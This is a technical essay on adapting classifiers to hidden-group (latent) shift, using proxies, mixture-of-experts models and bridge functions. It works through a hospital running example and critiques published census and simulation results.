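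The error also affects the adapted prediction. Under the wrong matrix, "group 2" contains all of the real group 2 and two sevenths of group 1, so only 28% of its members belong to the real group 2. Suppose the experts describe these wrong groups accurately and group 2's true share rises to 60%, as before. No mix of the two wrong groups contains that many real group-2 patients, so solving the linear equations for the weights gives −1.8 for group 1 and 6 for group 2. If we set the negative weight to zero, as Lipton and colleagues do, the prediction for the patient in the running example is 0.57. The correct value is 0.36, and the unadapted classifier gives 0.76. Keeping the negative weight gives exactly 0.36, because it subtracts the group-1 patients who were placed in the wrong group.

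There is no tie if the two rows are equally extreme, as in the running example, where moving either 0.2 or 0.8 outwards increases the penalty. For two groups with anchors, penalising the distance between the rows would avoid the problem altogether, because every wrong matrix that fits has its rows further apart than the true one. Minimum-volume matrix factorisation extends this idea to more groups.

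The tie also occurs in Prashant and colleagues' simulated data, which have three groups and a proxy with three values. The true rows are (0.7, 0.3, 0), (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0, 0.9), with variances of 0.082, 0.109 and 0.162. Replacing the middle row with (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) raises its variance to 0.161, still below the largest row variance, and all three true rows are still weighted averages of the new ones. The training objective would therefore have the same value for both matrices, even with perfect anchors and unlimited data.

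Another difficulty is choosing λ, the strength of the penalty. Prashant and colleagues try values from 0.001 to 10 and choose among them using held-out data from the training population. If they judge each value by how well the model predicts the proxy, they will rule out any λ so large that it spoils the fit, but they can't tell which λ leads to the right groups, because the wrong matrices predict the proxy just as well.

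### Choosing the number of groups

The developer doesn't have to know how many groups there are. Prashant and colleagues start with one group and add others one at a time, stopping when one more would not lower the reconstruction loss on held-out patients. The justification is that a model with too few groups can't reproduce the proxy's distribution when M has full rank, and groups beyond the number needed don't improve the fit.

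On a census task with three states as hidden groups, the loss stopped improving at three groups, the correct number. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the task used three training domains (D) in place of a proxy. A model with three groups can already reproduce any P(D|x) by treating each domain as a group, so the loss was unlikely to keep improving past three, even if there had been ten states.

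The rule can also stop too early if the proxy or the features are weak. In the version of the running example with a single yes-or-no feature, going from one group to two lowers the cross-entropy only from 0.573 to 0.568. With 1,000 held-out patients, sampling noise would hide this improvement about one time in fifteen, and the developer would then conclude that there are no hidden groups.

### Training the experts

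After the first stage, the encoder's outputs act as the gate of a mixture of experts:

$$\hat P(Y\mid x)=\sum_z \phi_z(x)\,E_z(h(x))$$

Here h(x) is a set of shared neural network layers and E_z is a final layer for group z. Training compares the mixture's prediction with the label, so the mixture can fit well even if individual experts are wrong for their own groups.

Prashant and colleagues share the lower layers because a separate network for each group could overfit when a group has few cases. If group 2 has 100 patients at hospital P, its expert only has to learn a final layer from them. But the shared layers learn mostly from the larger group. If some blood test matters only in group 2, the shared layers may not represent it well enough for the final layer to use.

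One could instead give the encoder's outputs to a single network as extra features. Prashant and colleagues prefer the mixture because they can adapt it just by re-weighting its gate. With a single network, there would be no obvious way to use the new group shares.

### Estimating the weights from a test batch

For the test population, the method re-weights the gate with the same formula it would use if the groups were recorded. Prashant and colleagues suggest estimating the weights with Lipton and colleagues' black box shift estimation. They don't retrain the encoder–decoder on the test data, partly because they assume that no proxy is available there.

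Black box shift estimation normally uses recorded groups, so the developer can count how many flagged patients at hospital P belong to group 2. Without recorded groups, the developer has to estimate that number by adding up the encoder's group-2 posteriors for the flagged patients. In the earlier example, the detector flagged 17% of hospital P's patients, and 8% of all patients were both flagged and in group 2. If the encoder wrongly puts that 8% at 12%, more files from hospital Q won't correct the weights.

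### Results on simulated data

Prashant and colleagues simulated three features, a binary label and three hidden groups. In the task with a proxy, groups 1, 2 and 3 make up 15%, 35% and 50% of the training population and 70%, 20% and 10% of the test population. The label depends on the features very differently in each group. For example, a higher value of the second feature makes the positive label more likely in group 1 and less likely in groups 2 and 3. A classifier trained mostly on groups 2 and 3 therefore does badly when group 1 becomes the majority.

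The other simulated task uses three training domains instead of a proxy, with the three groups mixed 0/70/30, 80/10/10 and 10/0/90 percent. Only the second domain contains all three groups, so the support condition requires labels from it.

The table shows accuracy in the test population, averaged over five runs, for these two tasks and two tasks based on census data. GroupDRO is designed to improve performance on the worst-off group, while IRM and V-REx are designed to find predictors that work equally well in all groups. DeepCORAL and DANN are designed to make the training and test features similar.

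| Method | Simulated, with proxy | Simulated, with domains | Employment | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.484 | 0.466 | 0.670 | 0.805 |
| GroupDRO | 0.465 | 0.443 | 0.654 | 0.807 |
| IRM | 0.465 | 0.453 | 0.663 | 0.819 |
| V-REx | 0.523 | 0.490 | 0.702 | 0.851 |
| DeepCORAL | 0.463 | 0.464 | 0.664 | 0.776 |
| DANN | 0.467 | 0.459 | 0.663 | 0.773 |
| Tsai and colleagues' kernel method | 0.485 | 0.462 | 0.689 | 0.856 |
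| Encoder and experts, without penalty | 0.870 | 0.794 | 0.710 | 0.856 |
| Encoder and experts | 0.896 | 0.811 | 0.709 | 0.883 |

On the simulated data, the encoder-and-experts method is right more than 80% of the time, while every competitor is about as accurate as a coin toss. Prashant and colleagues attribute the competitors' poor results to their reliance on a single predictor, and to the kernel method's lack of one of the two variables it needs. This explanation is plausible because the simulation makes the groups contradict each other. For the same reason, we can't infer much from the size of the gap about cases where the groups conflict less.

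The method worked even though the simulated data barely satisfy its assumptions. After adjusting for the other two features, patients at either extreme of the first feature almost certainly belong to group 1 or group 3, but group 2 lies in between. With the published parameters, the highest probability any patient has of belonging to group 2 is about 0.80 (or 0.98, if the noise value of 0.2 is a standard deviation rather than a variance). For three groups, the identifiability theorem provides a guarantee only when that maximum is above 0.8.

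Most of the gain remains without the penalty. In the task with a proxy, the penalty adds 2.6 percentage points and reduces the standard deviation between runs from 0.021 to 0.002. In the task with domains, it adds 1.7 points, less than half of one standard deviation. Wrong groups don't have to ruin the adapted prediction, which may explain why the unpenalised objective doesn't fail more often, even though it has many equally good solutions. In the example of the tie, wrong groups still produced almost half of the necessary correction.

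### Results on census data

Prashant and colleagues built five more tasks from American census data. In three of them the hidden group is binary, and one group grows from 5% of the training population to 95% of the test population:

- *Employment* predicts whether someone has a job. The hidden group is disability status, and the proxies are public insurance coverage and independent living.
- *Public Coverage* predicts whether someone has public health insurance. The hidden group is being above or below the average age, and the proxy is artificial and matches the group 80% of the time.
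- *Travel Time* predicts whether someone's commute takes more than 20 minutes. The hidden group is living in New York or California, and the proxy is artificial and matches the group 95% of the time.

The *Income* task predicts a person's income, and the *Mobility* task predicts whether someone lived at the same address a year earlier. Both use three training domains instead of a proxy, and the hidden group is the state of residence. The first domain is 20% Puerto Rico and 80% California, the second is 20% South Dakota and 80% California, and the third is 20% Puerto Rico, 20% South Dakota and 60% California. The test population is 90% Puerto Rico.

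| Task | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, encoder and experts | AUROC, ordinary training | AUROC, encoder and experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 0.670 | 0.709 | 0.626 | 0.718 |
| Income | 0.805 | 0.883 | 0.810 | 0.849 |
| Mobility | 0.755 | 0.758 | 0.691 | 0.704 |
| Public Coverage | 0.776 | 0.809 | 0.736 | 0.742 |
| Travel Time | 0.552 | 0.658 | 0.534 | 0.652 |

The method beats ordinary training on all five tasks, but by very different amounts. Travel Time improves most on both measures. For Public Coverage, accuracy rises by 3.3 points but AUROC by only 0.006, which is less than the standard deviation between runs (0.013). The method hardly improves how it ranks people on this task, so most of the accuracy gain probably comes from raising or lowering everyone's predicted probability. The task's training set has only 4,205 people, and about 210 of them belong to the group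 that makes up 95% of the test population.

On Employment, V-REx is 0.7 points less accurate than the method, a gap of about half V-REx's standard deviation of 1.4 points. The method has a clear lead in AUROC, with 0.718 against 0.671 for IRM, the best competitor.

The penalty made no difference on Employment. On Income it raised average accuracy from 0.856 to 0.883 and reduced the standard deviation from 0.052 to 0.001. The theory doesn't really explain this improvement, because the tie occurs here too. If the three domains are the same size, the probabilities that a Californian comes from each are 36%, 36% and 27%. California's row has a variance of only 0.002, compared with 0.056 for the other two states. The row could shift as far as 50%, 50% and 0% without changing the fit or the penalty. The penalty probably helps by keeping some training runs away from very uneven matrices, rather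 than by singling out the true one.

### How much the census tests can show

The hidden groups in the census tests were defined by disability, age and state, which are recorded columns that Prashant and colleagues withheld from their method. They created the shift by changing the proportions of these groups, so the latent shift assumption held by design.

The artificial proxies are similarly convenient. Prashant and colleagues generated them from the group alone, so they are independent of the features and the label within each group. Both have equally extreme rows, so the tie can't occur. The employment task is a more realistic test because its proxies are real and probably violate the assumptions. Someone who loses a job may lose the employer's insurance and move to public insurance, in which case the label affects the proxy directly. The method still improved on ordinary training, which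 is encouraging, although this is only one task.

Comparing the encoder's posteriors with the recorded groups would have checked the encoder directly. The published results consist of accuracy and AUROC, which don't show whether the method found the intended groups or others that also helped. They also lack comparisons with two other models. One that re-weights by the recorded groups would show how much of the possible gain the method achieves, and one that treats the proxy as the group would show whether estimating M improves results enough to justify the extra work.

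A change from 5% to 95% is also unusual because it multiplies the odds of belonging to the growing group by 361. A person whose posterior probability of belonging to that group was 1% under the training mix has a 78% probability after the shift. The adapted classifier therefore mostly uses a single expert, and a rough estimate of the weights is good enough as long as it is large. A shift from 10% to 30% would be a harder test of the weights, though there would be less to gain from getting them right.

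The choice of states probably also helped. Prashant and colleagues trained an income classifier on California and chose Puerto Rico and South Dakota because it did worst there compared with locally trained classifiers. They used the same states for Mobility, without selecting them for that task, and accuracy rose by only 0.3 points.

The competing methods had different information, which makes the comparison hard to interpret in either direction. GroupDRO, IRM and V-REx received the true groups during training, but they don't adapt to the test population. DeepCORAL, DANN, and the kernel method of Tsai and colleagues had access to test data during training.

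The kernel method was at the greatest disadvantage. It requires both a proxy and several training domains, but each task supplied only one of these, so Prashant and colleagues filled in random noise for the other. They describe this as a way to make the comparison fair, but it shows only that the method fails when half of its input is missing, not how the two approaches compare when both variables are available. Memory limits also restricted the kernel method to 5,000 training cases, 3% of the 170,000 available for Employment. On that task, Prashant and colleagues also compressed the 54 features to between 2 and 16 dimensions before applying the method. The kernel method still tied with the unpenalised encoder on Income.

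### Running time, code and later use

The kernel method was limited to 5,000 cases because its running time grows with the cube of the sample size. Using all 170,000 Employment cases would take about 39,000 times as long. The encoder's running time grows only in proportion to the sample size, for a fixed number of training steps. Prashant and colleagues measured the running time and memory use of both methods on the simulated proxy task. Their own method became faster on larger samples because training stopped after fewer steps, and its memory use stayed constant while the kernel method's increased. All the experiments together took about 48 hours without graphics cards.

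The code is public. According to Prashant and colleagues' instructions, its main function takes the features, labels, proxy, an indicator of which cases are test cases, and the groups z. The instructions don't cover what the function does with z, so someone whose groups are hidden would have to read the code to find out what to enter.

Only one other team seems to have tested the method. Rahiminasab and colleagues included it in a comparison on simulated data, where its errors were larger than the kernel method's at four of five shift sizes. The hidden variable in those data is continuous and does not influence the features, so no case can serve as an anchor.

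## Is knowing the group probabilities enough to fix the adapted prediction?

The adapted prediction can be wrong even if the encoder of Prashant and colleagues works perfectly and gives the developer every patient's group posterior and the group weights. This method trains its experts on the features and labels alone, which determine only an average of the experts.

### One equation for several experts

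Among hospital P's patients with features x in the running example, 76% have the disease and 20% belong to group 2. The two experts, e₁ and e₂, therefore have to satisfy

$$0.8\,e_1+0.2\,e_2=0.76$$

This is one equation with two unknowns. The true experts, 0.9 and 0.2, solve it, but so do many other pairs:

| Experts for groups 1 and 2 | Prediction at hospital P | Adapted prediction at hospital Q | P(Y=1, S=1 given x) |
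|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0 | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.152 |
| 0.9 and 0.2 (true) | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.176 |
| 0.76 and 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.243 |
| 0.7 and 1.0 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.272 |

All four pairs fit hospital P's labels equally well. With the third pair, re-weighting has no effect, because both experts make the same prediction. More labelled patients from hospital P would make the 0.76 more precise but would not rule out any of the pairs. With k groups, there is still only one equation for k unknowns.

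We can get from one solution to another by lowering e₁ by t·P(Z=2|x) and raising e₂ by t·P(Z=1|x), for some number t. This leaves the average at hospital P unchanged but moves the adapted prediction by

$$t\,\big(Q(Z{=}2\mid x)-P(Z{=}2\mid x)\big)$$

So the ambiguity is largest for patients whose group posterior changes most, and these are the patients who most need an adapted prediction. There is no ambiguity for anchor patients, because their posterior doesn't change.

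Identifying the predictor from P(Z|X) takes more information about the experts. Prashant and colleagues present the predictor as identifiable because the latent distribution is, but their theorem covers only P(Z|X).

### Using the proxy together with the label

The last column of the table shows where that information could come from. The four pairs of experts imply different probabilities that a patient has both the disease and S=1. In general,

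$$P(y,s\mid x)=\sum_z P(y\mid x,z)\,P(z\mid x)\,M_{zs}$$

which gives one equation for each value of the proxy. If M has full row rank, the equations determine the product of expert and posterior for every group. In the example, the second equation is 0.16e₁ + 0.16e₂ = 0.176, and only the true experts satisfy both. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues use equations of this kind to recover the experts once they have the proxy matrix.

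In the task with a proxy, Prashant and colleagues' training data already contain what is needed, since every patient has features, a label and a proxy reading. But their second training stage doesn't use the proxy. It could if the gate for a training patient were P(z|x,s), which is proportional to φ_z(x)M_{zs}, instead of φ_z(x). Half of the patients with these features and S=1 belong to group 2, so experts that output 0.7 and 1.0 would predict a disease rate of 85% for them. The actual rate is 55%, so training would rule out this pair. At deployment the gate would still depend on x alone, so hospital Q wouldn't have to record the proxy.

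This change requires S to be independent of Y given X and Z. Prashant and colleagues already assume this, although their theorem about the group posterior doesn't use it. If the independence fails, for example because losing a job changes someone's insurance, the proxy would directly introduce errors into the experts.

### Labels from more than one hospital

Labels from a second hospital can also show which pair of experts is correct. At hospital R, group 2 makes up 40% of patients and has a posterior probability of 0.6 at x. The disease rate among patients with features x is then 48% if the experts are 0.9 and 0.2, but 88% if they are 0.7 and 1.0. Labels for about 25 of these patients would usually be enough to distinguish the two pairs. For k groups, the developer needs labels from k hospitals whose group mixes are linearly independent.

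In Prashant and colleagues' variant with several training hospitals, the group posterior is identifiable as before, but the experts generally are not. Only one hospital has labels, so the developer observes Y for only one value of the hospital variable D, which gives one equation for the experts at each x.

We can therefore describe two worlds in which each hospital's distribution of patient files and hospital P's labels are the same, but the correct prediction at hospital Q is 0.36 in one world and 0.93 in the other. We cannot determine from these data, with any method, which prediction is correct. Even more unlabelled hospitals and perfect anchors in every group would not help.

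### Restricting the experts

The argument above lets the experts take any value at each x, independently of their values elsewhere. If they have to follow a simple rule, patients with different features can supply the missing equations. Suppose the disease rate within each group is the same for everyone, and consider a second set of patients, 5% of whom belong to group 2. Their disease rate is 86.5%, so

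$$0.95\,e_1+0.05\,e_2=0.865$$

Together with the first equation, this gives 0.9 and 0.2. A concept C works similarly. If the features affect the label only through C, all patients with the same concept value have the same experts, even when their group posteriors differ.

Prashant and colleagues restrict their experts by sharing every network layer except the last. This restricts the experts less than it seems to, because a shared layer with two units could compute e₁ in one and e₂ in the other, and each final layer could then use only its own unit. Any pair of experts is possible if the layers below are flexible enough, including 0.76 and 0.76, for which the final layers can be identical.

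The network then learns whichever solution its training favours. In the simulated data, the log-odds of the label are a linear function of the three features within each group, while the average over groups is more complicated. A preference for simple experts would therefore lead to the right ones, which may be why the method did so well there. In a hospital, the relation between a record and a diagnosis could be complicated within each group, and the same preference might lead to the wrong experts.

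### Adapting directly with the proxy

So the groups can be known while the prediction isn't. The opposite can also happen, because with a suitable proxy the adapted prediction follows from the data even when many different factorisations fit. This requires latent shift, the support condition and three further assumptions:

- S is independent of X and Y together, given Z.
- M has full row rank.
- The feature distributions P(X|z) are linearly independent, so no group's distribution is a weighted combination of the others'.

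There is no anchor condition. Under these assumptions, there are numbers v_s, one for each value of the proxy, such that

$$Q(x,y)=\sum_s v_s\,P(x,y,s)$$

To derive this, split both populations by group. Since w_z = Q(z)/P(z),

$$P(x,y,s)=\sum_z P(x,y\mid z)\,P(z)\,M_{zs},\qquad Q(x,y)=\sum_z P(x,y\mid z)\,P(z)\,w_z$$

If we multiply the first equation by v_s and sum over s, M_{zs} becomes Σ_s M_{zs}v_s. The result equals Q(x,y) if this sum equals w_z for every group z, or Mv = w in matrix form. Such a v exists because M has full row rank.

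The developer knows neither M nor w, but can find v from the features. Adding up the identity over the labels gives

$$Q(x)=\sum_s v_s\,P(x,s)$$

Everything here except v is observable. Any v that solves this equation for all x must satisfy

$$\sum_z P(x\mid z)\,\big(P(z)\,(Mv)_z-Q(z)\big)=0$$

The feature distributions are linearly independent, so every bracket must be zero and Mv = w. The weights that reproduce hospital Q's features therefore also produce the right labels. If the proxy has more values than there are groups, several vectors v solve the equation, but they all give the same Q(x,y).

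The version of the running example with a single yes-or-no feature provides a check. At hospital P, S=1 occurs in 32% of patients with X=1 and 23% of those with X=0. These two kinds of patients are 1.556 and 0.722 times as common at hospital Q, so

$$0.68\,v_0+0.32\,v_1=1.556,\qquad 0.77\,v_0+0.23\,v_1=0.722$$

The solution is v₀ = −1.41 and v₁ = 7.85. Among hospital P's patients with X=1, 58.4% have the disease and S=0, and 17.6% have the disease and S=1. The adapted prediction is

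$$\frac{-1.41\times0.584+7.85\times0.176}{-1.41\times0.68+7.85\times0.32}=\frac{0.56}{1.556}=0.36$$

which is correct, even though group 2 has no anchors in this version.

When the features have many dimensions, the developer can run black box shift estimation as if the proxy were the recorded group. The detector is then a classifier that predicts S, and its outputs still have to distinguish the hidden groups.

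### What the negative weight means

The weights v differ from the changes in the proxy's frequency. S=1 has a weight of 7.85 but becomes only 2.2 times as common at hospital Q. Weights can also be negative, which is impossible for a ratio of frequencies.

At hospital P, group 2 makes up 31% of patients with S=1 and 2.7% of those with S=0. Mixing these two sets of patients in any proportion gives a population with at most 31% from group 2, but hospital Q has 60%. The calculation therefore gives the S=1 patients a large positive weight and the S=0 patients a negative weight. Nearly all S=0 patients belong to group 1, so subtracting them removes the excess group 1 patients. Both weights would be positive for a hospital where group 2's share is between 2.7% and 31%.

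So the usual practice of setting negative weights to zero harms the prediction here. It would remove the S=0 patients, and the prediction would become the disease rate among patients with S=1, which is 0.55. A developer can avoid training on negatively weighted cases by training an ordinary classifier to predict the pair (Y, S) from x, then applying v to its output.

### Why the wrong groups need not matter

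The identity also explains when a wrong factorisation is harmless. Suppose a developer settles on a wrong matrix M′ that fits, uses the proxy and the label together to fit the experts, and chooses the group weights so that they reproduce hospital Q's features. Those weights are w′ = M′v. If P′(y,z|x) is the product of the wrong expert and the wrong posterior, the re-weighted sum is

$$\sum_z P'(y,z\mid x)\,w'_z=\sum_s v_s\sum_z P'(y,z\mid x)\,M'_{zs}=\sum_s v_s\,P(y,s\mid x)$$

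M′ has dropped out, so every such factorisation gives the same prediction. Here are the three matrices used earlier for the running example:

| | True matrix | Tighter matrix | Trivial matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(S=1) in groups 1 and 2 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.23 and 0.77 | 0 and 1 |
| Group-2 posterior at x | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Experts at x | 0.90 and 0.20 | 0.91 and 0.01 | 0.86 and 0.55 |
| Weights that reproduce Q's features | 0.44 and 6.00 | 0.72 and 5.72 | −1.41 and 7.85 |
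| Adapted prediction | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Prediction with weights from proxy frequencies | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.66 |

In the last row, the developer estimates each group's share at hospital Q from the proxy readings there and divides it by the group's share at hospital P. This gives the same weights with the true matrix but not with a wrong one, because the wrong groups are blends of the real ones, and the blend changes between hospitals. The errors cancel only when the weights come from the features.

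The errors also cancel only if the model can represent the wrong experts. Consider patients whose true group-2 posterior is 0.95. Under the tighter matrix, all of them are assigned to group 2, yet some must still be in group 1 and have the disease. A network that outputs valid probabilities can't reproduce this combination, so its adapted predictions may be wrong.

A proxy that can't distinguish some groups may still be good enough. If groups 1 and 2 have identical proxy readings, Mv = w has a solution only when w₁ = w₂, that is, when both groups grew or shrank by the same factor. Rahiminasab and colleagues merge such groups into classes and prove that the prediction can be identified if several labelled domains mix the classes differently enough. They also assume that, in every domain, the average label at each x is a mixture of one fixed value per class. A change in the mix of groups within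 a class could violate this assumption.

### Published relatives of the identity

The exact identity for Q(x,y) doesn't seem to have been published, but it follows from the stated assumptions, and several published results are close to it. Applying the group weights to the result of Pearl's matrix adjustment gives the same v, but this requires knowing M.

The closest counterpart is in *Transfer Learning with Label Noise* by Yu, Liu and colleagues (2017). Their hidden variable is the true label, and the training data contain only a noisy version of it. They weight the noisy labels to reproduce the test features, and prove under a linear independence condition that these weights satisfy w = Mv. They also simulated a case where 40% of the labels were wrong. There, an earlier method that ignored the noise, in effect treating v as if it were w, estimated the class ratio accurately only if the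 mix hadn't changed or almost everyone in the test population belonged to one class.

Yu and colleagues need the noise matrix because they want to predict the hidden variable itself, and they estimate it with methods that often rely on anchors. A developer who wants to predict a separate, recorded label Y can skip estimating the matrix.

The general form of this idea is the bridge function of proximal causal inference. In *Proximal indirect comparison*, Su, Rytgaard and colleagues (2024) use one to estimate what a treatment tested in one trial would have done for the participants of another, who differ in unrecorded ways. They weight the first trial's participants by a function of a proxy. Within each hidden group, given the recorded covariates, this function has to average to the odds of being in the second trial. A second proxy, recorded in both trials, makes it possible to find the function,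 as the features do in the identity above. Only the first trial has to record the proxy used for weighting. Su and colleagues note that the function may not be unique even though the estimated effect is. *Simultaneous Inference for Proximal Causal Learning with Weak Proxies* (2026) uses a related weighting function and notes that the same one works for every threshold of the outcome, much as v works for every label.

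When several hospitals have labelled data, *Domain Adaptation Optimized for Robustness in Mixture Populations* (2024) assumes that the target population is approximately a mixture of those hospitals' populations. The features must then follow the same mixture, so we can estimate its proportions from unlabelled target cases. If we allow negative proportions, hospital Q in the running example is 1.67 times hospital R minus 0.67 times hospital P. A developer with labels only from hospital P could work out both numbers from patient files, but would have no labels from hospital R to combine with those from P.

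### Precision with and without the groups

Subtracting patients makes the estimate noisier. With 1,000 training patients who have features x, and v known exactly, the adapted prediction of 0.36 has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. If the groups had been recorded, the standard error would be 2.4 points, so using proxies takes more than four times as many patients to reach the same precision. Estimating v adds further error.

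Tsai and colleagues argue that avoiding the groups saves effort, because a model of the hidden variable may spend much of its capacity on variation that has nothing to do with the shift. But a model with explicit groups can also make estimates more stable, since it keeps every probability between 0 and 1. *Transferring Causal Effects using Proxies* compares the two approaches for a causal effect in a new domain. With several training domains D, its direct formula is

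$$Q(y\mid do(x))=P(y\mid D,x)\,P(S\mid D,x)^{\dagger}\,Q(S)$$

where do(x) means that someone sets X to x, and † marks a pseudoinverse, which replaces the inverse for matrices that aren't square. The last two factors weight the training domains so that their patients with X=x have, in combination, the target's distribution of the proxy. The first factor applies those weights to the outcome. Neither the groups nor M appear.

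The other estimator fits a full model with hidden groups by maximum likelihood. The data don't determine all of that model's parameters, but the estimated effect still converges to the right value. In simulations with two training domains and 20,000 cases, the full model had an average error of 0.040, compared with 0.058 for the direct formula. With a third domain, the direct formula seemed slightly better. Both estimators had larger errors when the matrix P(S|D,x) was close to losing rank. A developer can check for this because the matrix involves only recorded variables.

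## Can the classifier be adapted without recovering the groups?

The weights v adapt the classifier without recovering the groups, by weighting each training patient according to the proxy. They require the proxy to be independent of the label within each group. A bridge function avoids that requirement. It assigns a number h(s) to each value of the proxy, chosen so that the average of h within each group equals that group's expert. In the running example, S=1 has probability 0.2 in group 1 and 0.8 in group 2, so at our x the numbers must satisfy

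$$0.8\,h(0)+0.2\,h(1)=0.9,\qquad 0.2\,h(0)+0.8\,h(1)=0.2$$

The solution is h(0) = 1.133 and h(1) = −0.033. Only averages of h are meaningful, so its values can lie outside the 0 to 1 range of a probability. The average of h gives the correct prediction in each group, so it also does in any mix of the groups. At hospital Q, 66% of patients with features x have S=1, and the average is 0.34 × 1.133 − 0.66 × 0.033 = 0.36, the correct prediction. Someone who knows h therefore needs only the proxy readings at hospital Q, not the group shares.

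### Finding the bridge function with a second proxy

The two equations above contain the unobserved proxy matrix and experts. Miao and colleagues found h from recorded variables by using a second proxy, T. For this to work, within each group, S must be independent of T and X, and T must give no further information about the label once we know x.

*Kernel Methods for Unobserved Confounding* (Singh, 2020) describes a study of mammography and breast cancer deaths that had two variables of this kind. Going to the dentist can't prevent breast cancer, and mammography can't prevent deaths from other causes. But in the data, women who went to the dentist died of breast cancer less often, and women who had mammograms died of other causes less often. Something unrecorded, such as the women's concern for their health, probably affected all four variables. Dental care can serve as T and death from other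 causes as S.

Let G be the table of group probabilities P(Z|T,x), with one row for each value of T, and let e be the column of experts at x. The independences give

$$P(S\mid T,x)=G\,M,\qquad P(y\mid T,x)=G\,e$$

We want an h with Mh = e. Multiplying both sides by G turns this into an equation between observable quantities:

$$P(S\mid T,x)\,h=P(y\mid T,x)$$

Conversely, any h that solves the observable equation satisfies G(Mh − e) = 0. If G is invertible, then Mh = e, so h is a true bridge function.

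Suppose that among hospital P's patients with features x, group 2 makes up 5% of those with T=0 and 50% of those with T=1. The hospital can't see these shares. It sees that 23% of the patients with T=0 have S=1 and 86.5% have the disease, while for T=1 the figures are 50% and 55%. The equations are therefore

$$0.77\,h(0)+0.23\,h(1)=0.865,\qquad 0.5\,h(0)+0.5\,h(1)=0.55$$

and the solution is again 1.133 and −0.033.

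Miao and colleagues wanted a causal effect, so they averaged h over the proxy readings of the whole population. At hospital P, 26% of all patients have S=1, so the average is 0.83. This is the disease rate we would see if everyone had features x and the groups kept their shares of 90% and 10%. The rate among patients who actually have features x is lower, 0.76, because a larger share of them belongs to group 2.

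The argument does not assume that S and Y are independent. For example, if the proxy is insurance, and insurance influences whether doctors make a diagnosis, the eigenvector method and the weights v both fail, but a bridge function can still exist.

### Continuous variables and completeness

For a continuous proxy, the matrix equation becomes an integral equation. For every value t of the second proxy,

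$$P(y\mid t,x)=\int h(s,x,y)\,f(s\mid t,x)\,ds$$

where f is the density of the proxy. The data determine everything here except h. In a linear model, two ordinary regressions are enough to solve it. If the average label is α₀ + α₁t + α₂x and the average proxy is β₀ + β₁t + β₂x, the bridge function is linear in s, with slope α₁/β₁. Its slope in x is α₂ − α₁β₂/β₁, which is also the formula Miao and colleagues give for the causal effect of x in the normal case.

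In general, completeness takes the place of the invertibility of G. Completeness means that if a function of the hidden variable averages to zero at every value of t and x, the function must be zero. Singh explains that if two functions of the hidden variable differ, their averages given the observed variables must differ somewhere. If the hidden variable is income in dollars and T has two values, completeness fails because many different relations between income and disease give the same two averages. For k groups, completeness holds at a given x if k of the group mixes at different values of T are linearly independent.

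Completeness guarantees that every solution of the integral equation gives the right prediction, even if there are several. For instance, with two groups and a proxy with three values, infinitely many functions h have the right average in both groups. To guarantee that a solution exists, Miao and colleagues assume a second completeness condition, on how T varies with S, and some regularity conditions.

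Estimating h is difficult even when these conditions hold. The integral smooths h, so two functions that differ by a rapid oscillation can produce almost identical averages, and a little sampling noise may determine which one is estimated. The prediction is less affected than the estimate of h, because it averages h over the proxy again.

### Bridge functions with a concept

Tsai and colleagues carried this over to prediction in two settings. In one, the training data contain a concept C, through which the features affect the label. C takes the place of the treatment, and the features X serve as the second proxy. The bridge function h(s,c) has to satisfy

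$$P(Y{=}1\mid c,x)=\sum_s h(s,c)\,P(s\mid c,x)$$

for every x at hospital P. The adapted prediction is

$$Q(Y{=}1\mid x)=\sum_{s,c}h(s,c)\,Q(s,c\mid x)$$

The example for the eigenvector method used patients who share a single concept value. Of those with X=1, 44% have S=1 and 62% have the disease. For X=0, the figures are 24% and 85%. Solving two equations gives h(0) = 1.133 and h(1) = −0.033 without eigenvectors. This calculation would still work if both groups had the same disease rate at this concept value, but the eigenvector method would fail.

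The bridge function remains valid at hospital Q because its average within each group equals P(Y=1|c,z), and latent shift implies that neither this probability nor the distribution of the proxy within the group changes. The support condition ensures that hospital P's data covered every group that occurs at hospital Q.

In exchange, hospital Q must supply unlabelled files containing X, C and S, whereas Alabdulmohsin and colleagues' methods need only X. Once adapted, the predictor needs only a new patient's features.

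### Bridge functions with several labelled hospitals

If there is no concept, several training hospitals can replace it. Each must supply features, proxy readings and labels, and the test hospital must supply features and proxy readings. The hospital D now plays the role of the second proxy, and h(s,x) has to satisfy one equation per hospital:

$$P(Y{=}1\mid x,d)=\sum_s h(s,x)\,P(s\mid x,d)$$

At hospital P, 32% of patients with features x have S=1 and 76% have the disease. At hospital R, where group 2 is more common, the figures are 56% and 48%. The two equations again give 1.133 and −0.033, and averaging them over hospital Q's proxy readings gives 0.36.

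Tsai and colleagues show that one hospital is not enough for this approach, because it provides only a single equation, which has many solutions. The obvious solution is the disease rate at each proxy value, P(Y=1|s,x), which in the example is 86% for S=0 and 55% for S=1. These rates reproduce hospital P's 76% exactly, but they give 65% at hospital Q. They don't carry over to Q because each rate depends on which groups the patients with that proxy value belong to, and this changes with the mix.

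For k groups, the method needs at least k hospitals and k proxy values. M must have full rank, and at each x, k of the hospitals' group posteriors must be linearly independent. The hospitals also need patients with similar features, since h is a separate function for every x.

Tsai and colleagues state both results under latent shift, but their proofs need only a weaker assumption. The distribution of features within a group may change, as long as the proxy stays independent of the features given the group and the experts stay the same. Hospital Q could therefore admit older patients within every income group, provided that age is among the features. Methods that estimate the group weights from the features would wrongly count this as a change in the mix. Bridge functions don't help if a feature means something different at hospital Q, because then the experts change.

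### A continuous hidden variable and a finite number of hospitals

In the setting with several hospitals, Tsai and colleagues prove identification fully only for a discrete Z. They use cosines to show what can go wrong otherwise. Let Z be an angle between −π and π, and suppose that among patients with features x, hospital number r has the density

$$P(z\mid x,r)=\frac{1+\cos(rz)}{2\pi}$$

A developer has data from hospitals 1 to k and finds a function h that fits all of them. Suppose its average at angle z differs from the true expert by cos((k+1)z). At each training hospital this error averages to zero, because cosines of different frequencies are orthogonal. At hospital k+1, the average error is

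$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\cos\big((k+1)z\big)\,\frac{1+\cos\big((k+1)z\big)}{2\pi}\,dz=\frac12$$

Adding hospital k+1 to the training data would reveal this error, but not one with the next higher frequency. When Z is continuous, some errors can go undetected no matter how many hospitals are included.

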